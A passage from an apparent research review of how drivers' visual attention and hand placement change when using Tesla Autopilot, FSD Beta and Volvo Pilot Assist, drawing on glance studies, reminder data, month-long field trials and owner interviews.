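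But the same review describes a later, larger naturalistic study in which shorter glances led to most of the rear-end crashes. This may be partly because short glances are so common. In manual driving, 96% of the Tesla drivers' downward and centre-screen glances were under two seconds, so a long glance would have to be 24 times as dangerous as a short one for long glances to cause half the crashes. With Autopilot on, 22% of these glances were long, so a long glance would have to be only about 3.5 times as dangerous.

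The threshold may also mean something different when the car is steering. A driver who looks away in manual driving stops correcting the steering, and the car can drift within a couple of seconds. Autopilot usually keeps the car in its lane, so the same glance is probably safer while the system is working. But if the system is following the wrong line or hasn't detected a stopped car, the driver has to look up, realize that the car isn't handling it, and act. Morando and colleagues wrote in their paper that nobody knows how much attention a driver needs with automation to match the safety of a conventional car (quoted in CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns*, 2021).

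Tesla drivers may look away for longer than drivers of other partly automated cars. Ulitskaya reports that the MIT researchers cited two earlier studies of cars with adaptive cruise control and lane centring, in which 8–11% of glances were long looks down or at the centre controls. The figure for Tesla drivers was 22%, but different roads, dashboards and ways of counting glances could explain much of the gap.

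Ebel and colleagues analyzed 10,139 sequences of touchscreen use in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars. The drivers were company employees, and the cars' built-in cameras tracked where they looked. When steering and speed were both automated, the average glance at the screen was 20% longer than in manual driving, and the odds of a glance over two seconds were 3.6 times as high. With only adaptive cruise control on, those odds were already 2.7 times as high. Much of the increase in long glances therefore appeared while drivers were still steering, so it isn't unique to Autopilot or even to Level 2 systems.

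### Drivers change as soon as they switch Autopilot on

In a 2021 conference paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando's team asked whether drivers gradually stop supervising as a drive goes on. They used recordings of 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to code where drivers looked and how they held the wheel around the times they switched Autopilot on and off, and during steady use.

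Immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, glances down and at the centre screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. Both behaviours continued until shortly before drivers switched it off.

If the main cause of the change were fatigue, boredom or trust that builds up during a single drive, drivers should have started out attentive and become less so. Time on automation within the drive is therefore a poor explanation for most of the change. The vigilance decrement, which took several minutes to appear in laboratory work, is thus less relevant here than the experiments might suggest.

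Two other explanations fit better. Owners may have decided on earlier drives how much supervision Autopilot needs, and settle into that routine as soon as it is on. Or they may switch it on because they already want to do something else, such as change the music or rest their arms, in which case some of them might have looked away even without Autopilot. The recordings can't distinguish between these explanations, because the owners chose when to use the system. A trial could do so if researchers told drivers when to switch it on.

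The routine a driver settles into could also become laxer over weeks or months, even though the change within each drive is immediate.

Attention returned near the end, so drivers may already have been preparing to take over in the recordings of the 290 disengagements. If so, those recordings understate how much drivers looked away in the middle of a trip.

### What the hands show

The 2018 British study *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?* by Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed video of 12 people who each drove a Tesla Model S on public roads for about 40 minutes. All of them had used features such as adaptive cruise control before. A safety driver sat beside them, and the researchers reminded them that they were responsible for the car whether or not Autopilot was on.

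Eleven of the 12 still drove for at least a minute without touching the wheel. The software at the time waited 60 seconds before showing a message to hold the wheel and another 15 seconds before sounding a tone. Drivers received the message 20 times and the tone seven times.

Banks and colleagues reported a total of 21.75 hands-free minutes in roughly eight hours. This appears to be a minimum, because it exactly equals twenty waits of 60 seconds plus seven of 15 seconds and so leaves out any hands-free stretch too short to trigger a message. Autopilot was also not on for the full eight hours. *Acclimatizing to automation* (Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes the original experiment as involving about 20 minutes of Autopilot per person, which would mean drivers were hands-free for at least 9% of Autopilot time.

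The experimenters prompted these drivers to switch between manual driving and Autopilot, so wanting to do something else doesn't easily explain why they let go of the wheel. One driver let go as soon as Autopilot came on and appeared to be watching things outside the car. This driver missed the message on the instrument display for 15 seconds, looked confused when the tone sounded, and took the wheel only after 77 seconds, when the safety driver intervened. A driver like this may be paying attention to the road without knowing what the car's alerts require.

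Four people misunderstood whether Autopilot was on. One of them wanted to see whether it would take an exit, and held both hands just off the wheel in case it didn't. A slight touch had already switched it off. When the car failed to turn, the driver took the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it", still unaware that Autopilot had been off. Another driver drank coffee for several seconds with no hands on the wheel. The road was clear, but the driver's posture suggested they weren't watching it.

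Autopilot gave one driver a collision warning for a car waiting in a turning lane, which the driver would have passed without concern. After this single false alarm, the driver overrode the system and drove by hand for the rest of the trip. The error led to disuse of Autopilot rather than closer supervision of it.

Banks and colleagues concluded that the drivers were complacent and over-trusted the system, and that carmakers should either leave part of the driving to people or automate it completely. Their evidence is thin for such a strong conclusion. They acknowledged that they had no eye-tracker, and they wrote that most of the drivers took on a monitoring role. Only two drivers did anything unrelated to driving. The study is better evidence that drivers become confused about what the system is doing. These drivers became confused even while trying to behave well in front of an observer.

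*Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues, 2018) found no relation between whether drivers had their hands on the wheel and whether their eyes were on the road. The researchers filmed 16 Tesla owners in their own cars for three days. All of them used Autopilot daily, mostly on highways. One group mostly kept their hands on the wheel, and the other mostly kept them off.

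A study of 16 people could easily have missed a weak relation. But if the finding is even roughly right, it is a serious problem for Tesla's original method of monitoring drivers, which measured force on the wheel. A reminder to hold the wheel could get drivers to put a hand back without making them look up.

Shutko and colleagues also found that the owners' glances away resembled those of people tuning a radio while driving by hand, though the owners' glances varied much more. This is mildly reassuring, because people tune radios every day without crashing. However, tuning a radio takes seconds, while an owner may use Autopilot for a whole commute, and a few owners may look away for much longer than the average.

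### Whether looking away means not paying attention

Morando and colleagues raised the main objection to their own glance data, which is that looking off the road does not "automatically imply distraction or inattention". Whether it does depends on the driving situation. A driver who reads the screen on a straight, empty road takes less risk than one who does it while merging. The 290 disengagements were all non-critical, so they show how people behave when little is happening. ScienceAlert pointed out that the study also didn't measure any effect on crashes.

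Ebel and colleagues review several studies of manual driving, which together partly support the idea that drivers choose easier moments to look away or do other tasks. Tivesten and Dozza found that drivers used what they could see of the road ahead to decide whether to start another task, and looked away more briefly when turning, following another car or meeting oncoming traffic. Liang and colleagues found that drivers avoided starting a task just before the driving got harder, but didn't put it off if the driving was already hard. Horrey and Lesch found that drivers knew which situations were demanding, but that this had little influence on what they did.

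There is less evidence about automated driving. Lin and colleagues studied drivers using Level 2 automation and found that they tended to stop their side task when a hazard was urgent. When the hazard was less urgent, they continued the task but switched their attention between it and the road more often.

The Mercedes data are less encouraging, because Ebel and colleagues found that automation affected drivers' behaviour at the touchscreen more than the car's speed or the curvature of the road did. If people lengthened their glances only when the road was easy, speed and curvature should have mattered more. Drivers appear to look away for longer simply because the automation is on. The analysis didn't measure traffic, though, so a driver may have correctly judged that nobody was nearby.

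InsideEVs, in its coverage of the MIT paper, reported hearing from some owners that they are more attentive with Autopilot on, though they may be describing effort. In *Driver behavior and workload in an on-road automated vehicle*, Stapel, Mullakkal Babu and Happee had 16 people drive a Model S over about 150 km of Dutch highway, partly by hand and partly with the automation on. Some already owned a Tesla and others had never used such a system. The drivers rated their own workload and also responded to sounds during the drive. Slower responses are assumed to mean that driving is taking more of their attention.

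The experienced owners felt that Autopilot reduced their workload, while the newcomers didn't. But the sound test showed no reduction in the attention that driving demanded. A later account of the research, *Automated driving reduces perceived workload but monitoring causes higher cognitive load*, reports that mental load on the test increased with automation, especially in complex traffic. Heikoop and colleagues report that the experienced owners rated their workload at 10% of the maximum on an empty highway and 24% on a busy city ring road. The owners apparently underestimated how demanding it was to supervise Autopilot.

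*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, an interview study, cites Stapel and colleagues as finding that attention didn't differ substantially between manual and partially automated driving. This is weaker evidence against Morando's results than it seems, because the sound test measures how busy a driver's mind is and doesn't record where they look. In *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found no difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving, but drivers were more likely to glance away from the road and do other things with the automation on.

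Heikoop and colleagues tested attention to the road more directly. Nine employees of a car company, all new to Autopilot, followed another car along British motorways and pressed a button whenever they passed under a bridge. They pressed it for 88% of the bridges. That is decent performance on a dull task, but the experiment had no manual drive for comparison, and the eye-tracking data were unusable. The drivers may have missed the other 12% because they weren't watching the road or because they forgot to press the button.

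### How the glance data fit with the 2019 result

The 2019 study measured whether drivers responded in time when they took over, and the later papers measured where drivers were looking. A driver who reads the touchscreen on a straight road, then looks up well before a bend and takes the wheel early, would be recorded as making a long glance in Morando's data and an anticipatory response in the 2019 study. The conference paper suggests this was common, since drivers changed their behaviour as they approached a disengagement.

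The studies also examined different events. The 2019 analysis looked at tricky situations, and the journal paper covered only non-critical disengagements. Neither shows where drivers were looking in the seconds before a dangerous situation began.

A rough calculation shows how much the timing of glances matters. Suppose a driver looks at the screen twice a minute, at random moments, for 2.5 seconds each time. Under the one-second standard that Business Insider reported, the driver will respond late to any hazard that appears in the first 1.5 seconds of a glance, even if they react the instant they look up. Those moments add up to 3 seconds a minute, or 5% of the time. The 2019 study counted about 390 timely responses to situations that drivers hadn't anticipated. With that many surprises, random glances at this rate should have led to about 20 late responses, but the annotators found none.

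These glance rates are invented, and the MIT drivers may have taken long glances away from the road less often. If they did look away this often, then either they must have chosen their moments well, most hazards gave some warning, or the annotators were generous about when each hazard began. The first two are plausible on a familiar commute, where a driver knows which bends and junctions cause trouble. They offer much less protection against a stopped vehicle that appears only when the car in front changes lanes.

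Because drivers looked away more, it is also more likely that they missed hazards that passed harmlessly, which the 2019 method couldn't count. The glance data don't show how many they missed, but do make it harder to assume the number was close to zero, especially for hazards in the mirrors, which drivers checked less often with Autopilot on.

The MIT team could narrow this down with recordings it already had, by coding where drivers looked in the ten seconds before each tricky situation. If drivers looked away much less in those seconds than during the rest of the drive, that would be good evidence that they time their glances. If they looked away just as much, the absence of late responses would be due more to luck or lenient annotation.

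The glance results are some evidence against the imperfection hypothesis, but they don't refute it. Drivers in this programme met a tricky situation about every 9.2 miles, yet they still watched the road less than when driving by hand. They might have looked away even more with a system that rarely erred, but none of the three papers compares drivers whose systems failed at different rates. According to ScienceAlert, Morando and colleagues suggested that drivers may misunderstand what Autopilot can do, and that good performance reinforces the misunderstanding. This is close to the mechanism the hypothesis proposes, but they didn't test it.

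## How behaviour changes over a month, and what attention reminders do

The Tesla owners in Morando's recordings relaxed as soon as they switched Autopilot on, but they had all used it before, so the recordings can't show how that habit formed. Trials that follow people from their first day with a system can show this. New users should watch the road at least as closely in the fourth week as in the first if Autopilot's errors make them cautious, and less closely if trouble-free driving makes them complacent.

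Most of the evidence from month-long trials suggests that drivers become complacent. But none of these trials reports how attention varied with the number of system errors a driver encountered, so they can't refute the idea that a system's imperfections keep drivers attentive.

### Fourteen newcomers and 3,858 reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* reports a study of 14 people who had never used partial automation. Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body, ran it with colleagues there and at MIT. Twelve of the participants were men, and the average age was 39. After half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road, each participant drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. The cars monitored the driver only by measuring torque on the steering wheel.

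When the sensor detected too little force, the car issued reminders in up to four stages:

1. A grey icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the centre screen, with a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. This stage was silent and could last about 15 seconds.
2. The hands turned red, the light flashed faster and a tone sounded.
3. Two tones sounded.
4. A continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and the driver lost Autosteer for the rest of the trip. The researchers call this a *lockout*.

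The 14 people drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders, or an average of one every 3.2 miles. Some drivers received far more than others, with a mean of 276 per person and a standard deviation of 381.

Drivers ended 98% of the reminders during the silent stage, after three seconds on average. They usually nudged the wheel, sometimes with a knee, or moved one of its scroll buttons. Only 72 reminders escalated, but 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 lockouts and three others had the remaining four. Three of these four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds, so they may not have understood what had happened.

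The driver already had a hand on the wheel in about half of the silent reminders that annotators could judge, and at the start of eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. Some lockouts may have happened because the driver held the wheel too lightly, but a driver with a hand on the wheel could also have been ignoring the alarms.

### The reminders moved hands more than eyes

Mueller and colleagues compared the 10 seconds before each reminder with the reminder itself and the 10 seconds after it. These are their estimates for reminders that ended in the silent stage:

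| Share of time | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the road, mirrors or side windows | 77% | 56% | 74% |
| Looking down or over the shoulder | 11% | 12% | 9% |
| Both hands off the wheel | 48% | 40% | 35% |

The reminders got some drivers to put a hand back on the wheel, but they also drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because the message appeared on the centre screen. The share of time drivers spent looking at the screen rose from 12% to 32%. After the reminder, drivers looked at the road slightly less than before it. Time spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as eating or using a phone, fell only from 26% to 23%.

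Louder warnings might work better, but the study had too few of them to tell. Drivers looked at the road 62% of the time before the reminders that escalated and 50% of the time afterwards. The change wasn't statistically significant, and only 30 of the 72 escalated reminders had usable video of the driver's eyes.

### What drivers learned in four weeks

The drivers' behaviour changed noticeably after the first week. By the fourth, they were getting more reminders but letting fewer of them escalate:

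| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent-stage reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Silent reminders rose 26% overall, but those that began with both hands off the wheel more than tripled, from about 52 per 1,000 miles in week 1 to 189 in week 4. Reminders to people who were already holding the wheel fell by about a third. These estimates come from multiplying the reminder rates by the share that began hands-off, and they are rough because a few drivers received many of the reminders. They suggest that most reminders were false alarms early on but not later.

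Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the fourth, although the published abstract says that people learned to respond more quickly. The silent reminders did become about 0.4 seconds shorter. The clearer change was that, after putting a hand back, these drivers let go again about a second sooner than they had at the start.

Drivers also changed where they looked around the time of the silent reminders. Between the first week and the fourth, glances down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points, while glances at the centre screen fell by 8. The share of time spent looking at the road probably changed little, but drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time on activities unrelated to driving.

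Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the reminder sequence and found "windows of opportunity" in it. A driver who knows the first stage is silent and carries no penalty can read a message, nudge the wheel when the blue light flashes, and go back to the message. The silent stage alone could last 15 seconds, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel a quarter of a mile. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people who learn that attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do just that.

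The MIT team proposed in 2019 that drivers learn the system's limits, and so know when to watch the road. Drivers could instead learn when the next reminder tone will sound, and so know only how long they can look away. In either case, they would look more skilful after a month and might have fewer lockouts.

The trade-off could still be an improvement if several short lapses are safer than one long one, which gives a hazard more time to develop unseen. But the study didn't measure crash risk or analyse whole trips. At 60 mph, the periods around the reminders would cover at most about an eighth of the time on Autopilot. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, which may account for some of the change.

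### Volvo drivers relaxed too

Another trial used Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also centres the car in its lane, controls its speed and requires the driver to hold the wheel. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) found that 10 people became more likely to handle electronics or let go of the wheel the longer they used the system.

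IIHS originally announced that signs of disengagement had more than doubled after a month, and that drivers were over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. It then found errors in the video coding, had all the Volvo footage recoded, and raised the figures to more than three times and 17 times. In its correction, IIHS described the 17 as a comparison with the start of the study. However, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same team, gives odds 17.4 times as high as in manual driving and 9.55 times as high as in the first two weeks, so IIHS seems to have mixed up the two comparisons.

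These large multiples come from very little driving. In the 2024 analysis, the same 10 people used Pilot Assist on highways for about one hour in total in the second half of the month. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or less than four minutes. The plausible range for the multiple of 17.4 is 3.4 to 88. Hands-free driving very probably increased, but 17.4 is only a rough estimate of how much.

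The 2024 paper added two more groups. Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software during the trial, first to keep the automatic steering working in more places and later to make the reminders more insistent, so the researchers divided 29 drivers by the version they had used. The table shows the share of highway time they spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or adjusting the car's controls.

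| Software | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours on Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| New steering (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| New steering and reminders (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

The first two groups were initially less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. This would fit drivers starting out wary and relaxing as nothing goes wrong. The third group was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning.

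Part of the difference between the groups may come from how much they used Pilot Assist. In the first half of the month, the average driver in the original group used it on highways for about 10 minutes, compared with two hours in the third group. If familiarity depends on hours of use, people in the third group may have got through their cautious period in a few days. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), similarly suggests that frequent highway driving made the change more immediate.

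The first update was also nearly a test of the imperfection hypothesis. A researcher who drove the cars afterwards found that the steering stayed on through some curves and past exits where it used to switch off. Drivers who used the improved version were somewhat more distracted in both halves of the month than drivers who used the original, as the hypothesis predicts. However, they almost never took both hands off the wheel, and the second-half figure comes from only 36 minutes of driving by 10 people. Reagan told IIHS that the researchers couldn't be sure the differences between the groups had anything to do with the software.

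The Volvo results help in judging Autopilot because the drivers borrowed the cars and weren't Tesla enthusiasts. Similar changes with another make suggest that neither Tesla's branding nor its fans are the whole explanation. The size of the change is less likely to apply to Autopilot. Pilot Assist let drivers add some steering of their own without losing lane centring, which may have kept their hands on the wheel, and the two systems may fail at different rates. Reagan and colleagues note that Morando's Tesla owners drove hands-free far more often than the Volvo drivers.

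### Beyond the first month

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, recorded her experience of driving a Tesla Model S for six months and published an analysis in 2017. Her awareness of her surroundings varied more with the automation than in ordinary driving, and she found herself susceptible to distraction. She also got confused about which mode the car was in and encountered unexpected interactions between modes. Her record covers a longer period than the trials, and she knew what to look for. But a single expert studying her own attention may watch the road more carefully than other owners do, and she can't report hazards she never noticed.

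For a larger study around Washington, D.C., the AAA Foundation's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), Virginia Tech researchers compared 30 owners, recorded in their own cars for about a year, with 120 people who borrowed a car for four weeks. The cars came from several makers, and all could steer and control their speed at the same time.

When the owners used both functions together, their odds of doing something other than driving that needed their eyes or hands were 80% higher than when they drove the same cars without the functions. They also looked away more often and for longer. The newcomers, by contrast, were more likely to do other things when driving manually.

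The AAA Foundation suggests that newcomers are still testing the system during a "novelty" phase and begin to over-rely on it later. That fits the first two Volvo groups, but comparing them can't show that any individual changed. The owners had chosen to buy these cars, and the newcomers had received detailed training that the owners hadn't. Mueller's drivers also had training, and their behaviour changed within weeks.

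The newcomers had crashes and near-crashes at a significantly higher rate with the automation on than with it available but off, possibly because they were still exploring its limits. They appear to be the same 120 people as in the NHTSA study of Level 2 driving, which found no relationship between these events and automation use. The two analyses counted different sets of events, 54 in one and 71 in the other. The NHTSA result is less reassuring than it first appeared, because the answer changes with the method.

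Some evidence suggests that drivers' effort does not steadily decline. Reagan and colleagues describe research by McDonnell and others, who tested people before and after six weeks of driving partly automated cars. At first, their mental workload was similar with and without the automation. After six weeks, it was higher with the automation on than in manual driving. Workload with the automation on had fallen since the first test, but only on the simpler of two highways. This suggests that practice makes supervising the automation easier on quiet roads but not on busy ones.

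The AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) announced a project using recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months. It will examine whether people switch the automation on because they plan to do something distracting or are getting drowsy. That would help separate the system's effect from drivers' reasons for using it, which is also difficult to do with Morando's data.

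### Do reminders, rather than errors, keep drivers watching?

Attention reminders might also explain the vigilance that MIT reported in 2019. Drivers may have kept watching because the car prompted them, rather than because it made mistakes. Mueller's drivers received a reminder every 3.2 miles, while drivers in the 2019 study met a tricky situation about every 9 miles. But most of the MIT cars ran older software that may have issued fewer reminders, so these figures don't show whether reminders were more frequent than tricky situations in the 2019 study.

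There is good evidence that reminders affect behaviour. Drivers put a hand back on the wheel within about three seconds of a reminder, and lockouts became rarer over the month. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which regular users found ordinary reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked lockouts, which would explain why drivers learned to respond just soon enough to avoid them.

But the reminders mostly changed the behaviour the sensor measured. Drivers nudged the wheel but then looked at the road no more than before. In the Volvo trial, the group with the most insistent reminders had hands-free spells of about four seconds in the second half of the month, compared with 11 seconds in the original group, yet it was the most distracted of the three. Differences in recruitment, training and highway driving may explain that result. Still, neither trial gives much reason to think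 that torque-based reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road.

Reminders that respond to where the driver is looking could work better, especially if they escalate quickly. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a car should give an audible and a visual warning within 10 seconds, and add a third kind of alert or begin an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds. In the cars Mueller studied, the silent stage alone could last more than 10 seconds. Tesla's Full Self-Driving came close to meeting the requirements in the IIHS tests.

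Researchers can't separate the effects of reminders and errors by comparing drivers who receive many reminders with drivers who receive few. Letting go of the wheel triggers the reminders, so inattentive drivers will tend to get more of them even if the reminders help. An experiment would need to vary both factors independently, by randomly assigning drivers to four groups:

- rare errors and few reminders
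- rare errors and many reminders
- frequent errors and few reminders
- frequent errors and many reminders

If errors keep drivers attentive, the two groups with frequent errors would watch the road more than the other two, whereas if reminders do, the two groups with many reminders would; either effect should appear at both levels of the other factor. The researchers should schedule reminders in advance at irregular times, so that drivers can't trigger them or learn the interval. They should measure glances over the whole drive and finish with an unexpected hazard, because a driver who has only learned to pass the monitor's checks may look attentive until then.

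This experiment should be done in a simulator or on a test track, but a carmaker could run a version of it on public roads with ordinary software updates. It would randomly assign cars to receive either a steering improvement or new reminders first, then compare the two groups before giving every car both updates. In the Volvo trial, every car received both kinds of update in the same order, while the researchers were also changing which drivers they recruited and how they trained them.

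Such a study would need far more than 14 drivers. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold requires about 16/*d*² people in each of two groups. For a moderate difference of half a standard deviation, that is 64 per group, or 128 in total, slightly more than the 120 newcomers in the Virginia Tech trial. A carmaker with an improving system would need to know whether reminders matter more when errors are rare. Testing that would require about four times as many people in total for an effect of the same size.

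## What drivers report, and how attention differs between less and more reliable systems

None of the month-long trials compared drivers whose systems failed at different rates. The closest comparison on real roads comes from Tesla owners who had both Autopilot and the much more error-prone FSD Beta in the same car. They described relaxing with Autopilot and watching FSD Beta closely, which fits the hypothesis that a system's imperfections keep drivers attentive. But they also used the two systems on different roads and for different reasons, so the error rate may explain only part of the difference.

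### One driver, two systems

For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Sina Nordhoff of Delft University of Technology and five colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users by video between February and June 2022. All could use Autopilot, and 82% also had FSD Beta. The interviewers asked separately about each system, including where drivers put their eyes, hands and feet, whether they stayed alert, and whether their habits had changed. Nordhoff sorted the answers into categories and counted how many people mentioned each. Suryana and colleagues appear to have used the same interviews, so their paper isn't independent evidence.

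| What drivers described | With Autopilot | With FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 | 0 |
| Mind wandering, drowsiness or sleep | 15 | 0 |
| Driving with no hands on the wheel | 21 | 2 |
| Driving with one hand on the wheel | 63 | 31 |
| Less mental or physical work | 73 | 0 |
| More mental or physical work | 0 | 25 |
| More stress | 0 | 19 |

About 84 of the interviewees had FSD Beta, so the smaller number of users can't explain a difference of 46 to none. But a driver who didn't mention looking away may still have done it, so the counts aren't estimates of how common each behaviour was.

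One driver claimed to have gone 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up, which would take around 40 minutes at highway speed. This is probably an exaggeration, though not one that would impress a safety researcher. Another driver took 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email while using Autopilot. The same driver had also read a whole newspaper on a phone while driving a Honda Civic, so the inattention was not entirely due to Autopilot.

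Drivers described FSD Beta very differently from Autopilot. One said, "I can't look away even for a half second." Another reported giving 200% attention to FSD Beta and about 80% of normal attention to Autopilot. Comparisons like this are valuable because they come from the same driver, so they can't be explained by the possibility that careful people are more willing to try an unfinished system.

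The interviews also contain a few accounts of what happened after an error. One driver admitted to over-trusting Autopilot at first, then hit some debris and realized that "I actually have to pay attention". That supports the idea that errors restore attention, but the same driver described spending much of the time on Autopilot looking into other cars and counting the people who were using their phones.

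A second driver was talking to a passenger when the car ran over a large block of Styrofoam that neither the driver nor Autopilot had detected. The driver still felt less prepared to take over from Autopilot than from FSD Beta because, they said, Autopilot had never done as much wrong. Using FSD Beta, the worse system, may therefore have made Autopilot seem better than it was. If so, the interviews exaggerate the difference in how prepared drivers feel, and people who had used only Autopilot might have trusted it less.

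### How often FSD Beta needed help

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) uses the same 103 interviews to examine why people switched the systems off. Drivers often took over from FSD Beta because they expected it to fail or because it behaved in a way no person would. Some also took over to avoid annoying other drivers or frightening a passenger.

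The interviewees' own estimates suggest that interventions were very frequent:

- One driver counted 43 disengagements in an 11-mile round trip, or about one every quarter of a mile.
- Another had never got further than about a kilometre without having to do something.
- A third doubted that FSD Beta could run for more than 10 minutes without a disengagement.

The first driver's rate is about 36 times the rate at which MIT's drivers met tricky situations. It probably isn't typical, since people remember bad trips and the interviewees didn't keep a log. But FSD Beta evidently interrupted many of these drivers far more often than Autopilot interrupted MIT's.

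This helps reconcile the interviews with the glance recordings. Morando's Tesla owners looked away for longer with Autopilot on, even though tricky situations were fairly common in the MIT programme. An error every mile may be enough to keep a driver's eyes on the road, while one every 10 miles may be too rare. But people in the cockpit experiments still missed many failures that came every minute and a half, so frequency doesn't fully explain attention. The consequences of an error may also matter. Missing a gauge failure had no consequences for the people in the experiments, whereas FSD Beta sometimes steered towards other cars.

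Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some takeovers may have been unnecessary, because nobody knows what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. One driver took over in a turn and then heard from a passenger that the car would have made the turn. The MIT study had the same difficulty.

More attention doesn't necessarily make the system safer. If FSD Beta required intervention 36 times as often as Autopilot, its drivers would have to be 36 times less likely to miss each error to keep the number of unhandled failures the same. The interviews can't show whether they were.

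### Other reasons to watch FSD Beta more closely

Road type is the most obvious alternative explanation. Drivers mostly described using Autopilot on highways and FSD Beta in towns, where they must deal with junctions, pedestrians and oncoming traffic. They would probably watch a town street more closely with any system, or with none. The driver who reported 80% attention with Autopilot said there isn't much to watch when the car is going straight.

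The interviews might have allowed a better comparison, between drivers' attention with Autopilot and with FSD Beta on the same streets, but the paper doesn't report it. Forty-eight people said they had used Autopilot on roads or in conditions it wasn't designed for, including ordinary streets. If they were relaxed with Autopilot on those streets but alert with FSD Beta, the road couldn't explain the difference.

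Two of the accounts counted under Autopilot suggest that the road matters a lot. One driver, who called the system "FSD", had nodded off on long, straight highways with no other cars in sight. Another had stopped paying attention on a highway trip and was surprised when "Full Self-Driving" took the correct exit. The absence of drowsy driving with FSD Beta depends partly on the researchers' decision to classify such cases as Autopilot, though they may have had good reason to do so, and owners may use the name "FSD" loosely.

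The interviewees had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months but FSD Beta for only eight, so they might have relaxed with FSD Beta later. However, Mueller's newcomers to Autopilot had changed their habits within four weeks. If time alone made drivers complacent, eight months should have been long enough for some interviewees to mention becoming complacent with FSD Beta.

Tesla first gave FSD Beta to people such as presidents of owners' clubs, and later to drivers who scored high on its measure of safe driving. It also warned them about the software. Many treated supervision as a job. One used an app to pick random addresses around town and spent evenings looking for mistakes to correct. A driver who is looking for mistakes will watch closely even if the software makes few.

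Drivers who might lose access to FSD Beta have a reason to watch the road besides the software's errors. One driver complained about receiving two of the five "strikes" that Tesla allowed before it took the software away. The car had issued them because its cabin camera detected a phone.

Several people switched FSD Beta off when they were tired because it demanded too much of them, while others turned Autopilot on because they were tired. One felt safer using Autopilot on highways at night in case they fell asleep for a second or two, and another valued it after a few drinks. Drivers were therefore using Autopilot when they were least attentive and avoiding FSD Beta at those times. That would produce a large difference in attention between the systems even if neither one affected how attentive anyone was.

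Drivers' own accounts may also be inaccurate. Forty-seven interviewees said that Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings because they no longer had to concentrate on small steering corrections. But recordings of other Tesla owners show that they checked their mirrors and side windows less often with Autopilot on. The interviewees may have behaved differently from the recorded drivers, or they may have noticed when they looked around but forgotten when they looked at the screen.

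System errors probably explain part of the contrast in attention, because the contrast is large, it appears within the same person, and drivers themselves attributed it to the systems' different reliability. But the interviews can't show how much attention would fall if FSD Beta became more reliable while the roads, drivers and penalties stayed the same.

### What familiar errors prepare a driver for

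Some FSD Beta users kept a foot over the accelerator instead of the brake because the car was prone to *phantom braking* (slowing sharply for no visible reason), and pressing the accelerator kept it moving. This was a sensible response to a frequent error, but it left them poorly prepared for times when the car failed to brake for a real hazard.

So an alert driver may be prepared for a different failure from the one that occurs. These drivers were watching the road, which should help with either kind of error, but they had their feet in position to respond to only one kind.

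Familiarity with a road had opposite effects with the two systems. Some people refused to use FSD Beta in an unfamiliar city because they didn't know how it would behave there. An Autopilot driver said they paid little attention on roads they knew, and the Styrofoam was on such a road. Knowing a route helps a driver anticipate a bend that the car takes badly, but not an object that has just fallen off a truck.

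Some drivers also temporarily stopped using the systems. After one car braked from 80 to about 40 mph on an open highway, its owner didn't use the feature for around a month. Another driver tested each new version of FSD Beta on the same stretches of road, and avoided a stretch until the next update if the car repeatedly did something bad there. These drivers were matching their use of the system to its performance, as well-calibrated drivers should. But this means fewer errors per mile could partly reflect where and when owners chose to switch the system on.

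Supervising FSD Beta was also demanding enough to remove much of the reason for using it. One driver compared it to having a 12-year-old on their lap, and others preferred to drive themselves. If a system keeps drivers attentive by exhausting them, they may stop using it before it makes them safer.

### What larger surveys found

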